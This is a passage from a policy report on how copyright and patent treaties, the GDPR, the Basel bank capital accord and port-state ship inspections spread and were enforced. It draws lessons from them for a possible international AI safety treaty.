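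Rivalry over security is the hardest of the three to address. The Chinese and American governments can use models that nobody sells in Europe, so a European rule gives them little reason to slow down, and equal treatment of developers gives them none. A minimum standard binding both countries could help, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying, because a country that secretly breached it might gain the lead its rival fears.

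## What the copyright and patent treaties changed

The Berne Convention is about 140 years old and TRIPS is about 30, so there has been time to see which governments changed their laws and why.

### Copying before Berne

In the first half of the nineteenth century, publishers in Brussels reprinted new French books without permission and sold them for less than the Paris editions. This was usually legal. Schulman's *International Copyright in the United States* explains that most countries' early copyright laws protected only their own nationals or works first published there.

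Before the Berne Convention, France and other European countries made bilateral copyright treaties, each with its own terms. France signed one with Belgium in 1852, the same year it began to protect foreign works even if their home countries did not protect French ones.

From 1790, United States law protected American authors but let anyone reprint a foreign book, and Congress did not change this until 1891. From the 1830s, American publishers led the opposition to protecting foreign authors, according to *How the United States Stopped Being a Pirate Nation* (Rothchild, 2024). They did not want to pay royalties to British authors or face British competitors in their own market.

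The United States as a whole probably gained from the copying. Khan (2004), in *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?*, examined copyright registrations, book prices, lawsuits and the accounts of a large publisher, and concluded that the country had benefited. She also found that its choice of copyright law depended on its level of economic development.

### From ten signatories to 182 members

When governments met in Berne in the 1880s, several of them, especially Germany, wanted one copyright code for every country. According to Dinwoodie's *The Development and Incorporation of International Norms*, national laws already differed too much for that, and a strict code might have kept other countries from joining. The governments settled on national treatment with a few minimum rights, most of which members' laws already provided.

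Britain argued for national treatment and little else. In 1885 its publishers' association warned the Foreign Office that other countries might form a copyright union without Britain and cancel their existing treaties with Britain, which would leave English books unprotected everywhere outside the British dominions. According to Deazley's *Commentary on International Copyright Act 1886* (2008), the warning helped persuade the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to let a British delegate negotiate and vote.

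Belgium, France, Germany, Great Britain, Haiti, Italy, Liberia, Spain, Switzerland and Tunisia signed the Berne Convention in 1886. It had 76 members by its centenary, according to WIPO's *The Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1986). WIPO's official list, *Convention de Berne pour la protection des œuvres littéraires et artistiques* (2025), has 182. Haiti, Montenegro, Liberia, Indonesia and Syria left and later rejoined.

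National treatment does not explain all of this growth. More than 70 of the 182 members joined after TRIPS came into force in January 1995. WTO members have to follow Berne's main rules anyway, so joining Berne added little to their obligations. Some countries joined for other reasons. North Korea, for example, joined in 2003 without belonging to the WTO.

Members also strengthened the minimum rights over time. The 1886 text gave authors control over translations for only ten years after publication. In 1908 members abolished formalities for foreign authors. In 1928 they added the right to be named as the author, and in 1948 they required protection for most works to last at least 50 years after the author's death.

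Every revision needed unanimous consent, and a country could stay on an older version. Until the end of 1980, Japan kept an early rule that let anyone translate a foreign book into Japanese if no authorised translation had appeared within ten years. Pakistan, Malta, Zimbabwe and Lebanon have still not accepted the copyright rules of any version later than 1928, although the first three must follow the 1971 rules as WTO members.

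The 1967 revision included concessions to developing countries that many other members thought went too far. Too few members ratified its copyright rules for them to take effect. Governments negotiated a replacement in 1971 and have not revised the rights since.

If the United States had accepted national treatment in 1790, British novelists would have had American copyright from the start. But national treatment would not help a French novelist stop unauthorised translations in a country that let anyone translate its own authors' work. For that, the novelist needed a treaty that set a minimum translation right.

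### Why the United States took a century to join

British delegates reported in 1885 that the United States would soon find it difficult to stay out. It joined on 1 March 1989.

In the meantime, the United States protected foreign authors only under certain conditions. The 1891 law covered them only if their countries protected Americans, and it required books to be printed in the United States, which benefited American printers. Even in the early 1950s, Schulman wrote, a foreign book in English lost its American copyright unless someone printed an edition in the United States within five years.

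American publishers could still get protection across the union by publishing a book in, say, Canada at the same time as in New York, because the 1886 text covered books published in a member country even if their authors came from outside. The United States therefore got some of the treaty's benefits without accepting its duties. Britain objected to the printing rule, and in 1914 it obtained a protocol that let members refuse protection to works by Americans.

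As the Berne Convention's minimum rights increased, the United States found it harder to join because American law still relied on formalities and gave a shorter term of protection. The leading members refused to relax the convention on these points, but in 1952 they signed a separate treaty, the Universal Copyright Convention, that made the same concessions. WIPO calls the episode a great setback for the Berne union. If an AI treaty were too strict for a major power, governments could similarly negotiate a weaker treaty alongside it to bring that country in.

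By the 1980s American companies were selling films, music and software worldwide. Other governments could answer American complaints about piracy by pointing out that the United States had not joined Berne. Claggett (2017), in *The Impact of International Copyright Treaties and Trade Agreements*, counts at least 31 provisions of American law that Congress had to amend to comply with Berne, a process it did not finish until 1994, when it restored protection for older foreign works. This fits Scotchmer's theory that a country gains from protecting foreigners' works and inventions once its own authors and inventors earn enough abroad.

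Berne achieved this with almost no enforcement between governments. According to Dinwoodie, no member took another to formal dispute settlement in more than a century. Under the current text, members can take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but more than two dozen, including India, Indonesia and Turkey, have opted out. Authors could sue pirates in national courts. Most members had also joined because they wanted copyright protection, and a treaty can work with little policing when its members already want to do what it requires.

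### What TRIPS did to patent law

TRIPS is a better test of whether a minimum standard can change a reluctant government's law, because many of the countries that accepted it did not want its patent rules.

*International patent protection* (Park, 2008) scored the patent laws of 122 countries from 0 to 5. A country gets up to one point for each of five things: the kinds of invention it lets people patent, the patent treaties it has joined, how long patents last, the legal tools available to patent owners, and the absence of restrictions such as compulsory licences.

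| | Average, 1960–1990 | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean of all countries** | 1.80 | 2.58 | 3.05 | 3.34 |
| **Coefficient of variation** | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| **India** | 1.03 | 1.23 | 2.27 | 3.76 |
| **China** | 1.33 | 2.12 | 3.09 | 4.08 |
| **United States** | 4.14 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| **Burma (Myanmar)** | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so its fall means that countries' scores moved closer together. This happened because weaker laws became stronger. The American score did not change after 1995, as one would expect if TRIPS largely wrote rich countries' standards into a treaty.

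Part of the increase is circular, because signing TRIPS adds a fifth of a point to a country's score. Burma had no patent law, and its score of 0.20 comes entirely from having signed. Park compared 1990 with 2005 across five income groups and found that joining treaties accounted for only 27 to 39 per cent of each group's increase. The rest came from changes in the law.

It is harder to say how much of that increase TRIPS caused. India is good evidence that TRIPS mattered, because it stopped granting patents on medicines themselves in the 1970s and brought them back in 2005, when its extra time under TRIPS ran out. The evidence from China is less clear. About half of its increase came between 1995 and 2000, before it joined the WTO in December 2001, although it may have been preparing to join. Ethiopia's score rose from 0 to 2.00 over the same five years, and it was not a WTO member.

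Park also mentions pressure from regional agreements such as the North American Free Trade Agreement and the European Patent Convention. Countries with growing research industries had their own reasons to protect inventions. The largest average increase, 1.85 points, was in the second-richest group, which included South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Mexico. The poorest group gained only 1.03 points, partly because it had more time to comply and less money for patent offices and trained staff.

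In separate trade deals, the United States also asked for more than TRIPS required. Claggett says that Australia needed about 100 pages of legislation to carry out its 2004 agreement with the United States, while the United States changed nothing in its own law. American negotiators obtained exceptions where American copyright was weaker than the usual standard. For example, ordinary radio stations in the United States don't have to pay to play sound recordings, and American trade agreements allow this. Meng argues in *Property Right or Development Strategy?* that outside pressure also strongly influenced China's treatment of foreign copyright.

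Park's figures show that patent laws became stronger and more alike after TRIPS. But without a comparable group of countries that TRIPS did not affect, they cannot show how much stronger the laws would have become anyway.

### Whether anyone enforced the new laws

Countries get credit for enforcement in Park's score if, for example, their laws let a judge stop a suspected copier before trial. Whether or how often judges use this power doesn't affect the score.

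Papageorgiadis, Wang and Magkonis, in *Factors contributing to the strength of national patent protection and enforcement*, measured patent law and its enforcement separately in 43 WTO members from 1998 to 2011. They used Park's index for the law and another index for how well patent offices, courts, police and customs did their work. Enforcement was stronger in countries with higher incomes, more spending on research, more children in secondary school, and more patent and trademark applications from companies. Openness to trade made no significant difference.

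One suggested explanation is that patent owners press the authorities to act, so a country with more owners gets better enforcement. Better enforcement could also lead to more patent applications, since companies have more reason to apply where courts uphold patents. Using the previous year's applications to predict enforcement only partly addresses this possible reverse causation.

All 43 countries belonged to the WTO and the data begin three years after TRIPS came into force, so the study cannot measure how TRIPS affected enforcement. Papageorgiadis and colleagues instead cite earlier work by Brander, Cui and Vertinsky for the view that TRIPS had no effect on enforcement in practice. They add that members' patent systems now differ mainly in enforcement, rather than in law as before.

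A newer index supports the distinction between law and practice. *Patent Enforcement Across 51 Countries* (Papageorgiadis and Sofka, 2020) added records of patent lawsuits and extended the data to 2017. Argentina and Indonesia had strengthened their laws to comply with TRIPS, but enforcement stayed weak. Britain and Romania improved enforcement without changing their laws.

Both enforcement indexes draw partly on sources from interested parties, including the American government's annual list of countries it accuses of protecting intellectual property badly and a software industry estimate of piracy. A country in conflict with American companies may therefore score worse than the performance of its courts justifies. But this alone is unlikely to explain the gap in Argentina and Indonesia.

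AI safety could easily repeat the pattern. A legislature can copy a testing law from abroad in a few months, but it takes much longer to train and pay people who can tell whether a developer's tests were any good.

### Patents without new medicines

Supporters of stronger patents in poor countries hoped that drug companies would then do more research on the diseases of the poor. Kyle and McGahan (2012) tested this in *Pharmaceutical Investments Before and After TRIPS*. Countries introduced patents at different times and suffer from different diseases, so if the supporters were right, research should have increased on diseases common in countries with new patent laws.

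Drug research increased when rich countries introduced patents. When developing countries introduced them, companies did not then invest more in the diseases most common there, probably because a patent keeps competitors away but does not give patients money. Suppose a drug costs $1 billion to develop and would help 20 million people who can each pay $10. The company would receive at most $200 million, with or without a patent. An earlier version of the study, *Investments in Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS* (Kyle and McGahan, 2009), suggests that other ways of paying for research may suit these diseases better.

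Drug research is slow and many of the patent laws were recent, so some of the effect might have appeared later. But the study suggests that the number of laws a treaty's members pass is a poor measure of its effect.

### Two disputes at the WTO

TRIPS gave Berne's rules the enforcement procedure they had lacked. A WTO panel hears a complaint, and its report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

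The first copyright case to reach a panel was against the United States. A 1998 law let many bars, restaurants and shops play music from radio and television without paying the songwriters. The EU complained, and in June 2000 the panel found that the law violated Berne's minimum rights, which TRIPS incorporates. Arbitrators valued the EU's loss at about €1.2 million a year. Congress left the exemption in place, and in 2003 the United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years.

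The American government brought the other case, against China, in 2007. It made three main complaints:

- **Banned works.** China denied copyright to works that its censors had prohibited. The panel ruled against China.
- **Seized goods.** Customs officers could auction counterfeit goods after simply removing the false trademark. The panel ruled against China on this too.
- **Criminal thresholds.** Prosecutors could charge a pirate only above certain limits, such as 500 illegal copies. The panel found that the United States had not produced enough evidence that these limits let commercial pirates escape.

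China changed its copyright law and customs rules in 2010. It did not have to change its thresholds for criminal prosecution, even though these most affected whether pirates went to prison.

The complainants in these cases relied on minimum standards because national treatment alone would have been of little use to them. The American exemption applied to American songs as well as European ones, and China denied copyright to banned Chinese books as well as foreign ones.

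The disputes also show that a written rule is much easier to challenge than a government's daily practice. Anyone can read a statute, but to prove that a country prosecutes too few people, a complainant needs evidence about that country's markets and police. A government that loses can sometimes pay to keep its law. Neither side appealed in either case, which matters more now that the WTO's appeals body has stopped working.

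### Free-riding more than a race

Weak copyright was mostly a form of free-riding. The United States refused to protect British authors because its readers got cheap books and its publishers paid no royalties, while Britain bore the cost of rewarding the authors. It was not acting out of fear that publishers would otherwise leave for a laxer country. India similarly stopped patenting medicines to make them cheaper and build up its own drug industry.

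There was some competition for business, since Belgian reprints took foreign sales from French publishers and American printers feared losing work to British ones. But France responded by strengthening its copyright protection for foreigners, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. Berne and TRIPS are therefore evidence that treaties can reduce free-riding, at least on paper. They provide little evidence about whether a treaty can stop governments from undercutting one another to attract companies.

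The role of exporters in strengthening copyright is the least encouraging part of this history for AI. As the United States gained authors, film studios and software companies, it wanted stronger copyright abroad and accepted more of it at home. South Korea may have followed a similar path with patents. But copyright brings publishers income, while safety rules impose costs on AI developers, so a country that gains a frontier developer may become less willing to regulate. The companies that would profit from strict rules, such as auditors and security firms, are much smaller than the developers.

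Copyright owners also do much of the enforcement themselves. A novelist can find a pirated edition in a shop and sue the publisher. But someone at risk from an untested model may not know it exists, particularly if the developer uses it only internally.

Finally, the harm from weak copyright protection was financial, so countries could tolerate delays and breaches. British authors lost royalties for a century before the United States protected their work, and the EU could accept $3.3 million for songs that American bars had played without paying. Money cannot make up for an accident that kills thousands of people, so an AI treaty has to prevent breaches, whereas a copyright treaty can rely on compensation afterwards.

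## What the GDPR changed outside Europe

Unlike the copyright and patent treaties, which spread over decades, the GDPR began to apply on a single day, 25 May 2018, so researchers could compare what companies outside Europe did just before and just after that date.

### Did companies protect everyone?

Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere that spring, and many commentators took this as proof of the Brussels effect. Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, checked whether other companies had done the same. The "California effect" is an older name for the same idea, from the belief that carmakers build all their American cars to California's strict emissions rules because making two versions would cost more.

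Frankenreiter collected weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 popular websites from November 2017 to October 2019. Companies outside the EU ran 357 of these sites, and for them he saved the version that American visitors saw. Between April and July 2018 the American versions grew by an average of 16.7 per cent, compared with 59.6 per cent for the European sites.

A longer policy does not necessarily give everyone more rights. Pinterest showed all its users a new policy, but offered rights such as deletion only to those in Europe. Frankenreiter therefore also used a sample of 246 sites whose policies had been checked by hand against nine of the GDPR's requirements, such as telling users that they can have their data erased.

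| October 2018 | Average number of requirements met (out of 9) | Sites meeting more than half |
|---|---|---|
| **European sites, for European users** | 6.13 | 73 of 96 |
| **US sites, for European users** | 2.98 | 52 of 150 |
| **US sites, for American users** | 1.23 | 10 of 150 |

Of the 150 US sites, 58 promised Europeans more than they promised Americans. Some companies extended European rights and then withdrew them. In April 2018 Airbnb told its American users that they could ask it to erase their data, but by January 2019 it offered this only "in certain jurisdictions". Facebook asked Europeans to opt in to facial recognition but switched it on automatically for many Americans. Before the GDPR took effect, Facebook also moved its users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to an American one. Some commentators thought it did so mainly to avoid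 European enforcement.

After examining the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies, Frankenreiter also concluded that the cost of running two versions was probably not a major reason why some companies protected everyone. If it had been, sites with many European visitors should have been the most likely to adopt a single strong policy, and very large sites the least likely, because they can spread the cost of a second version over more users. Some companies may simply have wanted a reputation for protecting privacy.

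*Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found that the GDPR had more influence. Of the 177 firms in the study, 75 per cent used the same privacy policy for American and European users. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis think this is partly because following different standards within one firm is costly. Part of the disagreement may come from policies like Pinterest's, which use the same text for everyone but give Europeans more rights.

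The best predictor of whether a firm gave Americans European protections was whether it had an office in the EU, according to NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, an interview with the two researchers. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that European colleagues persuade American staff to take the GDPR seriously. But the GDPR can cover non-Europeans' data that a company handles through a European office, so some of these firms may have been obeying the law rather than exceeding it.

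### What websites did, as opposed to what they promised

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, measured what websites did rather than what they promised. An opened web page often contacts other companies that supply advertisements, videos or visitor statistics, and any of them can collect data about the visitor. Many also place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later. Peukert and colleagues followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018 and counted the outside domains each contacted.

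| Location of website | Main audience | Immediate change in outside domains contacted | Immediate change in those placing cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| **EU** | Outside EU | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| **Outside EU** | EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| **Outside EU** | Outside EU | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The GDPR did not legally apply to the last group, so its decline is the evidence for a Brussels effect. The decline was small. These sites contacted about 15 outside domains on average, so a fall of 2.2 per cent means roughly one fewer domain for every three websites. It was also brief, and by November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their use of cookies had also recovered by October, but it fell again at about the time Apple and Firefox introduced new restrictions on tracking.

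Even the small decline may overstate the voluntary response. Peukert and colleagues inferred each site's audience from its web address, language and traffic. In 2018 it was often unclear which foreign sites the GDPR covered, so some owners may have removed trackers because they feared it applied to them. The study also had no comparison group of websites that the GDPR could not have affected.

The two studies' results may differ because they measured different things on different websites. A company can limit a right to erasure to Europeans by asking where a person lives, but a tracker is part of a page that everyone loads, so removing it for everyone may be simpler. The owner need not mention the removal in the privacy policy, so Frankenreiter's method would miss it, as he acknowledges. He also studied some of the most popular websites, while Peukert and colleagues found that most of the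 decline came from less popular ones. Small sites are less able to afford separate versions, so their result fits the cost explanation better than his does.

Smaller suppliers of these web services also lost market share. Google lost some business after the GDPR took effect, but proportionally less than its competitors, so its market share rose.

### Did other countries copy the law?

By March 2025, 172 countries had data privacy laws (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*). An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted such laws since Sweden passed the first in 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has since counted 179 of 240 jurisdictions with such rules.

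The total is a poor measure of the GDPR's influence, because Greenleaf had already counted 132 countries by early 2019. More than three-quarters of the 172 had a law before or very soon after the GDPR took effect, although many had followed the EU's 1995 privacy directive. The GDPR's influence is more likely to show in how countries have rewritten those laws. Greenleaf concludes in *Global data privacy laws 2025* that revisions now matter more than new laws in countries that had none.

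About eight African countries have revised or are revising their older laws to match the GDPR, Boshe and Goberna Caride report in *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order*. They link this to the EU's adequacy requirement for data transfers. Mauritius amended its law partly to meet the GDPR's requirements, and under Nigerian rules, European court decisions should have persuasive effect on issues that Nigeria's own rules do not cover.

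The GDPR's extraterritorial reach can also encourage other countries to copy it. In a 2018 case, a Kenyan court heard the argument that the GDPR applied to any business that dealt with Europe, and that this left Kenyans exposed if they failed to protect Europeans' data. The next year, Kenya passed a law closely resembling the GDPR.

Another route is Convention 108, a 1981 Council of Europe privacy treaty that sets a minimum standard and is open to countries outside Europe. Joining its updated version, Convention 108+, and enforcing it properly may be enough to earn adequacy, according to *The Modernized Convention on Personal Data Protection*, which recommends that Canada consider doing so. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank critical of EU regulation, says that the EU promoted the original convention as a stepping stone to GDPR-style rules. At least five of the eight African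 countries, including Mauritius and Senegal, have joined the original convention. Their laws may therefore reflect both the treaty and the hope of adequacy, and the two influences are hard to separate.

Some countries had their own reasons for adopting privacy laws. Several Latin American constitutions gave people a right to see and correct data about themselves before the EU had any privacy law. This right, called *habeas data*, grew out of military rule, when families needed official records to search for relatives who had disappeared. Guatemala adopted it in 1985 and Brazil in 1988. By 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR, 14 of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean had comprehensive privacy laws, and seven more had them by 2022.

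Asian governments have borrowed selectively from European privacy law. Zhang (2025), in *The EU's Digital Footprint*, compared the privacy laws of Japan and Singapore with European law from the 1990s to the 2020s. European influence grew steadily in Japan, mainly through diplomatic contact and shared membership of international bodies. It remained weak in Singapore, whose main concern was staying competitive. Zhang also cites Corning's study of the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, in which domestic demand for regulation grew as people did more online and the GDPR served as a template. China adopted many of the GDPR's consumer protections but rejected its principle that privacy is a fundamental right.

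State legislators in the United States could also use California's privacy act as a model. *Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2019) describes the act as a competitor to the GDPR in setting the standard for American law. By July 2026, 24 states had comprehensive privacy laws, but Congress had not passed one.

### Market access or adequacy?

Access to the European market gives companies a reason to comply with the GDPR. It gives their governments little reason to pass a similar law, because the companies must obey the GDPR for their European customers anyway. Adequacy decisions do give governments a reason, because only a government can earn one, and it does so by meeting the EU's minimum standard.

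Adequacy decisions seem to benefit the countries that receive them. Ferracane et al. (2023) estimate that about 7 per cent of digital trade, measured by value added, shifted towards countries with adequacy decisions and away from others. But few countries have received one. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club*, by Hoekman, Santi and colleagues, counts 14 decisions between 2000 and 2020. It also finds that the EU's agreements with the United States account for an important part of the increase in trade, so a small country might gain much less.

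The EU has not always applied the standard strictly. Schwartz (2019) found that adequacy gave the EU leverage, but that the EU negotiated with each country and accepted different routes to compliance. *EU adequacy assessments* says that trade interests led the European Commission to approve some countries that fell short of EU standards, although its criteria have since become stricter. A minimum standard loses some of its value if the country enforcing it also wants to trade with the applicants.

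Adequacy probably did more than market access to bring foreign laws closer to the GDPR, especially in countries that were already revising theirs. Market access did more to change company behaviour, though less than the examples of Google and Facebook suggested. Neither explains most of the 172 laws. More than 60 countries outside the EU have also adopted their own adequacy tests, assessing whether another country's privacy laws are good enough for their residents' data to be sent there, according to the law professors Chander and Schwartz. They warn that these countries apply the test inconsistently, which favours the largest companies. If governments copied the AI Act but set their own conditions for market access, they could create the same difficulty for AI developers.

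### Clearview AI and the limits of a fine

Clearview AI, an American company, sells facial recognition software mainly to police forces. It says it has collected more than 60 billion images, and much of its database comes from websites and social media. In May 2021 campaigners complained about the company to regulators in France, Austria, Italy, Greece and the United Kingdom. Clearview said it did not operate in the EU (Fortune, 2021), but the GDPR also covers companies that monitor people in the EU from abroad.

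Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not followed its orders, and the Netherlands fined the company €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. Austria found that Clearview had broken the law but did not fine it. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said that Clearview had paid none of the EU fines and that regulators had found no way to enforce them, according to Briefly's *Clearview AI faces criminal heat for ignoring EU data fines*.

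noyb then filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. They could face prison if a court convicted them, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). This might work where the fines failed, since executives may want to travel to Europe even if their company has nothing there for regulators to seize.

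Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, under rules that Britain had kept after leaving the EU. Clearview appealed, arguing that the regulator had no jurisdiction. In October 2023 a tribunal decided that Clearview's activities fell within the law's territorial reach but outside its subject matter, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains. Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal thought the GDPR did not cover the activities of foreign governments.

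The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that collecting and sorting images for later profiling was itself a form of monitoring. Even if it were not, Clearview's work would still be "related to" its customers' monitoring, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. A foreign company can therefore come under the law by supplying the data that its customers use to monitor people. Regulators might use similar reasoning against an AI developer whose customers use its model to monitor people in Britain.

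The ruling sent the question of whether Clearview had broken the law back to the lower tribunal, and in December 2025 the Upper Tribunal let Clearview take the dispute over jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than three and a half years after the fine, the parties were still arguing about whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

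Clearview is an extreme case because it had little European business to lose. A company with offices in Dublin and millions of European customers cannot ignore a fine so easily. But the case shows that a regulator may have no way to collect a fine from a foreign company, even after a court confirms that the law applies to it.

### Ireland and the one-stop shop

Enforcement against companies that do have European offices has depended heavily on Ireland. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main establishment. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most investigations into them. Clearview had no establishment in the EU, so several national regulators could fine it separately.

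Ireland also depends on these companies for jobs and tax revenue. Critics say this gives it a reason to enforce the law gently, and that other countries could attract headquarters by doing the same, creating a race to the bottom inside the EU. Because all the members have the same law, they would be competing through enforcement, as Konisky and Woods found American states did. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained that nearly all of the major cross-border cases Ireland was leading were still unresolved. Decarolis and Firullo likewise argue that regulators' incentives help explain why the intensity of oversight varies between EU countries.

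The critics are less convincing about why the companies are in Ireland. Google and Facebook opened their Dublin headquarters years before the GDPR, and low corporate tax was a large part of the attraction. Lenient privacy enforcement did not bring them there, though it may have helped Ireland keep them.

The Irish regulator rejects the criticism. It says that large investigations take time because its decisions must survive in court, and that it accounted for more than two-thirds of the fines across Europe in 2022. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, then the largest fine under the GDPR, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. Meta and TikTok challenged their fines in court.

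Other European regulators are partly responsible for these figures. They can object to a draft decision by the lead regulator, and if the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board decides. In December 2020 Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but it raised the fine to €225 million in 2021 after the board intervened. In the Meta case, Ireland proposed no fine at first, then imposed one of €1.2 billion after the board required it to. Countries that share a minimum standard can therefore limit competition through lax enforcement if they can overrule one another's decisions. But the board could do little about a case until Ireland produced a draft.

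A 2025 EU regulation is meant to address this problem by setting deadlines, though it leaves Ireland in charge of the same companies. Regulators will normally have 15 months to complete a cross-border investigation, plus up to 12 more in the most complex cases. The new procedure applies from April 2027, almost nine years after the GDPR took effect.

### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR. One proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that has no realistic way to identify the people concerned. Another would clarify that developers can use personal data to train AI on the basis of their "legitimate interests", without asking each person for consent. Companies would also have to report fewer data breaches to regulators, and would have 96 hours instead of 72 to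 do so.

These changes would also affect countries that have or want adequacy decisions. The EU requires their data protection to be essentially equivalent to its own, so a weaker GDPR would lower the standard they have to meet. Countries that copied the original text would have to choose between keeping stricter rules than the EU's and amending their laws again. The EU can lower the GDPR's standards without consulting the countries that followed it, whereas TRIPS members would have to agree before its minimum standards could be lowered.

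## What worked in banking, shipping, bribery and company tax

Banking, shipping, bribery and company tax show better than copyright or privacy whether an international rule can stop governments from undercutting one another, because firms could gain directly from laxer rules. A shipowner could register a ship in Liberia without moving it, and a multinational could book its profits in Bermuda. A bank with a lenient regulator could lend more cheaply than its foreign competitors, and an exporter whose government tolerated bribes could take contracts from a rival whose government did not. A country that tightened its rules alone risked losing business, as in the game between countries A and B.

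### Banking: the 8 per cent rule

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that lends 100, using 95 from depositors and 5 of capital, can lose 5 before it fails. Capital costs more than deposits, so a bank that needs less of it can charge borrowers less. In the 1980s Japanese banks had this advantage and won more than a third of international lending.

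Several Latin American governments stopped paying their debts after 1982, and Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that foreign competitors would take their customers. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard and signaled that they might require foreign banks in New York and London to meet it too. By December the other members of the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank regulators from rich countries, had accepted a similar plan.

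The final accord of July 1988 required internationally active banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. A $100 loan to a company counted in full, so a bank had to hold $8 of capital against it. A $100 home mortgage counted for half and required $4, and bonds issued by rich countries' governments required none. Each government wrote the accord into its own rules, since it was not a treaty.

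The political scientist Ethan Kapstein regarded the accord as a solution to a shared problem. Every regulator wanted safer banks, but none wanted to put its own banks at a disadvantage. In his view, American and British leadership resolved the dilemma. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue instead that domestic politics drove the proposal. American politicians had to satisfy voters who were angry about bank rescues without severely weakening American banks, and an international rule shifted part of the cost to foreign banks.

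The threat to market access is the best evidence for Oatley and Nabors's view. They say that agreement came only after the United States used its financial power to remove the status quo as an option. For example, if Japan gets 4 when nothing changes and 3 under the accord, it will refuse to sign. But if refusing means losing access to New York and London, and so is worth only 1, Japan will sign and end up worse off than before. A country that expected to gain from the accord would not have needed this pressure, unless it was holding out for better terms. Japan did win one concession, which let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital.

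Average capital at major banks in the participating countries rose from 9.3 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996, according to *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of more than 130 research papers for the Basel Committee. The increase was largest in countries that had started near or below the 8 per cent minimum, as one would expect if the minimum mattered. About 100 countries had adopted the accord by 1999, although only a dozen or so had negotiated it.

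Investors may also have pushed banks to hold more capital, partly because the accord made banks easier to compare. Jackson and colleagues could not separate the two causes using averages alone, but several studies found that weak banks rebuilt their capital faster when regulators applied a standard firmly. Jackson and colleagues found no persuasive evidence either way on whether the accord achieved its other aim, fair competition between banks from different countries.

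The risk weights left a loophole. A loan to a very safe company required the same 8 per cent capital as a loan to a shaky one, so a bank could sell its safe loans to investors, keep the risky ones and report the same ratio as before. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had turned about $200 billion of non-mortgage loans into securities, equal on average to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted loans. Jackson and colleagues warned that for some banks the ratios were starting to lose their meaning. The financial crisis came ten years later, and many of the banks that failed or needed rescuing had met the minimum.

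Regulators have since tightened the rules, but the old fear remains. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the last set of Basel reforms by a year because it did not know when the United States would apply them.

### Shipping: inspections in port

A merchant ship is subject to the law of the country where its owner registers it. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands accept ships from owners anywhere for a fee, and together they register nearly half of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. Critics call these registers flags of convenience. An owner can change flags while the ship, its crew and its customers stay the same, so a country that enforces strict safety rules on its own fleet can quickly lose much of it.

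In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. France could not make Liberia inspect its ships better, but it could inspect those that came into French ports. Under the Paris memorandum of 1982, 14 European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate such inspections. Their inspectors board foreign ships, check them against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions, and detain any that are too dangerous to sail. If a ship earns $20,000 a day, ten days in detention cost its owner $200,000 in lost earnings, plus repairs.

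The memorandum and several of the conventions also contain a "no more favourable treatment" clause. Inspectors in Rotterdam hold Liberian ships to a convention's standards even if Liberia has not joined it. The clause is almost the reverse of national treatment, since ports must not treat ships from non-member states better than ships from member states. Shipowners therefore cannot escape the rules by registering in a state that refuses to join, at least on voyages to Europe.

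The inspectors also changed how registers compete for shipowners. The Paris authorities publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often they detain each flag's ships. Ships from blacklisted flags face more frequent inspections and can lose access to the region's ports after repeated detentions. A bad record therefore makes a register less attractive to owners who trade with Europe.

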